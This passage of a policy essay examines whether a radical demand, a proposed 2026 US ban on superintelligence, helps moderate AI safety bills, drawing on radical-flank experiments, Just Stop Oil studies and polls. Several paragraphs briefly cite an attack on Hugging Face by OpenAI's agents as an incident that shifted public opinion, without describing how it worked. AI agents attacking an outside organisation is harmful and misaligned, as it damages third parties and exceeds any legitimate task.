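Another is concession after refusal, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated in 1975. They asked some students to accompany young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked other students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. All refused, but half agreed when they were then asked to go on the zoo trip. A third group heard about the counselling but was asked only to go on the zoo trip, and 25% agreed. Contrast with the larger request therefore explained little of the increase on its own. In a follow-up experiment, the effect disappeared when a different person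 made the second request.

That last result matters to a divided movement because if one group demands a ban and a separate group then asks for audits, nobody has made the legislator a concession. The ban's own sponsor would have to offer the milder bill. Agreeing to a trip to the zoo is also very different from voting on a law, so these percentages can't be used to predict votes in Congress.

Familiarity works more slowly than contrast or concession, through the years of "softening up" that Kingdon described. It can help the ban itself, while the other two help only the milder bill.

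### How it could do harm

People may judge a moderate proposal by its association with a radical one, for example by assuming that anyone who wants audits secretly wants a ban. Opponents of the moderate proposal have a reason to encourage this. Just Stop Oil, a British group, disrupted traffic and sporting events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how, during the group's campaign, the government and right-leaning newspapers tried to link it to the Labour Party.

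Backlash occurs when people turn against a cause because they dislike how its supporters behave. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Newer experiments, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found less harm. In these, 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK read about moderate or extreme climate protests. The researchers concluded that disruptive protests can alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence that such protests reduce support for the wider movement or for climate action.

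A far-reaching demand can also mobilise opponents. A company that ignored a bill on safety reports might hire lobbyists to fight a ban, and could then use them against the next bill on safety reports. Opinion surveys can miss this effect, because a bill can lose votes in Congress while the public's view of it stays the same.

### Experiments on radical flanks

A movement's radical flank is its most far-reaching part, and the radical flank effect is that part's effect, good or bad, on support for the moderate part. The most useful experiments for judging bills are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), because they separated a group's demands from its tactics. Each participant read about one group, whose demands and tactics could each be moderate or radical, then read about a second group, which was always moderate,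 and said how much they supported the second group.

The first experiment was about animal rights. The radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals, and the moderate one was to improve conditions on factory farms and encourage people to eat less meat. Groups with radical tactics blocked traffic and poured animal blood on streets. The second experiment was about climate change. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out in cars and buildings over 15 years. The radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

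The table shows average support for the second, moderate group. The figures for demands are simple averages across the two kinds of tactics.

| First group had | Animal rights: 1,116 people, 7-point scale | Climate: 1,656 people, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate demands | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical demands | 5.15 | 71.5 |

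Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. If opinions follow a bell curve, that effect would raise a group's support from 50% to about 56%. Participants also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, although its description hadn't changed, which is good evidence of contrast.

Radical demands made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment the gap was half a point, with a margin of error of nearly three points, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. But radical demands reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 2.53 when its demands were radical and 4.46 when they were moderate.

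Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which probably made contrast more likely. Simpson and colleagues also point out that opponents in a real dispute would try to link the two groups, which nobody did in their experiments.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab, the research organisation that commissioned the surveys.

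The protests probably caused only part of this rise, because COP27, the UN climate summit, took place at the same time. The stronger evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so this relationship accounts for about 0.02 points of extra support, roughly a third of the average increase of 0.06.

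Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies. If anything, it was linked to slightly lower support, though this could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation. Support tended to fall among people who started with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth and to rise among those who started with a lot.

A German study found a clearer political divide. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, comments on left-leaning news sites became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. These shifts did not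 last. People who comment on news sites are also not typical of the public, so the study is better evidence about public argument than about public opinion.

### From protests to bills

A ban bill makes a far-reaching demand through a very conventional tactic, so the results of Simpson and colleagues suggest that it would do little by itself to make an audit bill more popular. Campaigners who blocked the entrance to an AI laboratory might create a stronger contrast with moderates, but they would probably become less popular themselves.

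The studies also measured how people felt about organisations, but a sponsor needs votes for a particular bill. Someone may think better of Friends of the Earth and still oppose a fuel tax. In both experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics did not change participants' views on the wider cause.

Legislators have another reason to care about a stronger bill, which is that it might pass if they reject the weaker one. In the agenda-setter model, a pivot whose favourite point is 20 will accept a bill of up to 40 if the alternative is no law. Suppose this pivot believes that rejecting the bill would leave a 10% chance of a full pause, at 100, and a 90% chance of no law. The average distance from their favourite point would then be:

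0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26

The pivot would accept anything up to 46. This effect doesn't depend on appearances, and it disappears if the pivot is sure the pause can't pass. A sponsor who wants to use a strong bill as leverage therefore has to convince the pivot that the bill has some chance of passing, perhaps after the next election or accident.

### The dispute among AI campaigners

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, a fellow supporter of a halt, complained that other people worried about AI were using their position as a foil. They said that many of these people privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, the kind of conditional commitments that Karnofsky favoured. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had proposed such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between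 a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that companies then used this framing against campaigners.

If they were right, their demand had made scaling policies, a moderate measure, look reasonable by contrast, as supporters of radical flanks hope. But they thought those policies gave companies an excuse to continue. The contrast therefore helps supporters of a pause only if the moderate measure leads towards a pause rather than replacing it.

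Leahy and Gabe went further and called their allies' silence lying. One reader asked whether most people at these organisations agreed with Leahy and Gabe, and worried that this standard would lead to accusations of dishonesty against people who genuinely disagreed. Another replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20. Karnofsky did something similar when he wrote that he would pause immediately if it were up to him and then argued for less. Leahy and Gabe could still answer that audiences remember the policy a person promotes most often, and so get the wrong idea of what that person believes.

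Their moral argument doesn't depend on the experiments, because they thought people should state their beliefs even if doing so seemed to raise the risk of disaster. But they also predicted that openness would work. If respected organisations all said that AI development should stop, a politician who agreed would no longer be alone in saying so. PauseAI makes a similar case for organising the public. It reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but said she could not act without public support. On this view, a plain demand is useful because it tells potential supporters what to ask for. One anecdote from a group seeking support is weak evidence, but it fits Overton's account of how politicians behave.

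Just Stop Oil is a better-documented example of a demand setting the terms of debate. Berglund and colleagues found that the group made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and compelled politicians to address it. But the group struggled to control what people heard. The most common subject categories for newspaper articles that mentioned it were civil unrest and crime, and 1,353 articles in two years used the word "eco-zealots". A pause bill is less likely to be associated with crime, but also less likely to get press coverage.

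Critics of far-reaching demands also worry that if campaigners call for an emergency halt and no disaster follows, people may conclude that they raised a false alarm. The damage to their credibility depends on what they predicted. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the campaigners understand the danger and that there is no danger. If the campaigners gave a 20% chance of a disaster within two years and none happens, the voter's confidence in them should fall only from 50% to 44%. If they gave a 90% chance, it should fall to 9%.

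Supporters can reply that taking precautions against fire is sensible even if the house never burns down, and that a successful pause would prevent the events that would have shown it was needed. Both replies are sound, but neither will persuade a voter who remembers a confident prediction that gave a date. A sponsor can protect their credibility by giving a probability or by pointing to incidents that have already happened.

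### Opinion before and after the ban proposal

Sanders announced the proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026. If the proposal made moderate regulation more acceptable, support for it should have risen afterwards. But much of that support already existed, according to research from earlier in the year reported by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, the AI Policy Institute in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Engagious in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

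| Dates in 2026 | Source | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February to 20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults | 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI |
| 3 to 7 April | Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the US might lose its lead to China |
| 10 and 11 June | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards beat both no regulation and a ban |
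| 28 July to 20 August | Engagious | Focus groups of conservatives and liberals | Participants supported six moderate policies whether or not they feared catastrophe |

The September proposal can't have caused opinions that people already held in June. Earlier calls for a pause might have contributed, since Sanders introduced his data centre bill in March and campaigners had been asking for a halt since 2023. However, support was broad from the start. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that voters chose mandatory standards whatever the alternative was, so the standards appealed to them even without a ban for comparison.

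In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December, 91% of Americans wanted the US to establish safety guardrails for AI. The difference between 65% and 91% doesn't show a change in opinion, because the polls asked different questions. A person can want guardrails and also think that the government has done enough to provide them. A fair test would put the same question to similar people before and after 3 September.

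Even with that test, it would be hard to separate the proposal's effects from those of other events around the same time. On the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Warnings from AI company employees, the White House Accord and the midterm campaign followed within weeks.

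The incidents had probably begun to affect opinion before the ban was proposed. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious tried to persuade people that AI might cause a catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August it replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the effect as sizable but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the attack may not explain the whole effect.

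People changed their view of how plausible a catastrophe was. In the first round they had already supported the moderate policies, which included government testing, incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. A shocking incident may therefore matter more for a pause than for a law on incident reports, because a pause makes little sense to someone who doesn't believe in the danger.

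An earlier experiment supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. This happened without a politician proposing a ban. Even among those who had not read about the deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. A survey in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise found more support for regulation among people who thought AI was risky, although a correlation can't show which opinion came first.

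Cosponsor lists are a better guide to legislators than polls are, because Congress records the date on which each member signs a bill. When Sanders announced the ban, Axios named one cosponsor, Casar. A sudden rise in signatures on the FRONTIER Act after 3 September would be consistent with contrast, but the analyst would need to check whether signatures had already been rising since the Hugging Face attack in July. Suppose the act had gained four cosponsors per month before the proposal and five per month afterwards. The proposal could then account for at most one additional cosponsor per month, and the election or a new AI model might explain that increase instead.

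The moderate bills don't appear to have gained much support that autumn. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month. These setbacks make it unlikely that the ban proposal gave the moderate bills a large, immediate benefit, but they don't prove that it hurt them, since the negotiators already disagreed about testing and government power.

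The clearest sign of contrast came in December, when Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran moved to launch a House caucus on AI safety. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, Whitesides, a Democrat, said that people in Washington too often treated the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, which he called "a false choice". He was using a ban to make his own position look moderate, as the Alignment Research Center had used a moratorium in 2023. But Sanders had proposed to ban superintelligence, not all AI, so the ban Whitesides described went further than the actual bill. The caucus also included a Republican, Moran, but nothing suggests that he joined because of the ban.

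Sanders also wanted to get candidates talking about superintelligence. After the election he said AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country. He is not a neutral judge, and AI is a wider subject than superintelligence. The year's incidents and the data centre disputes could also have prompted candidates to talk about AI. A researcher could check his claim by counting how often candidates mentioned superintelligence, as opposed to jobs or electricity bills, in the weeks before and after 3 September.

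An experiment could separate the effect of the proposal from that of the incidents. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read about the Hugging Face attack, the proposed ban, both or neither, and then ask everyone about the FRONTIER Act. With 1,600 participants, 800 would read about the ban and 800 would not, which is just enough to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab has sought funding for a related study with about 1,600 people and eight conditions. Each condition would have at most 200 people, so a comparison between any two would reliably detect only effects about twice as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, or larger.
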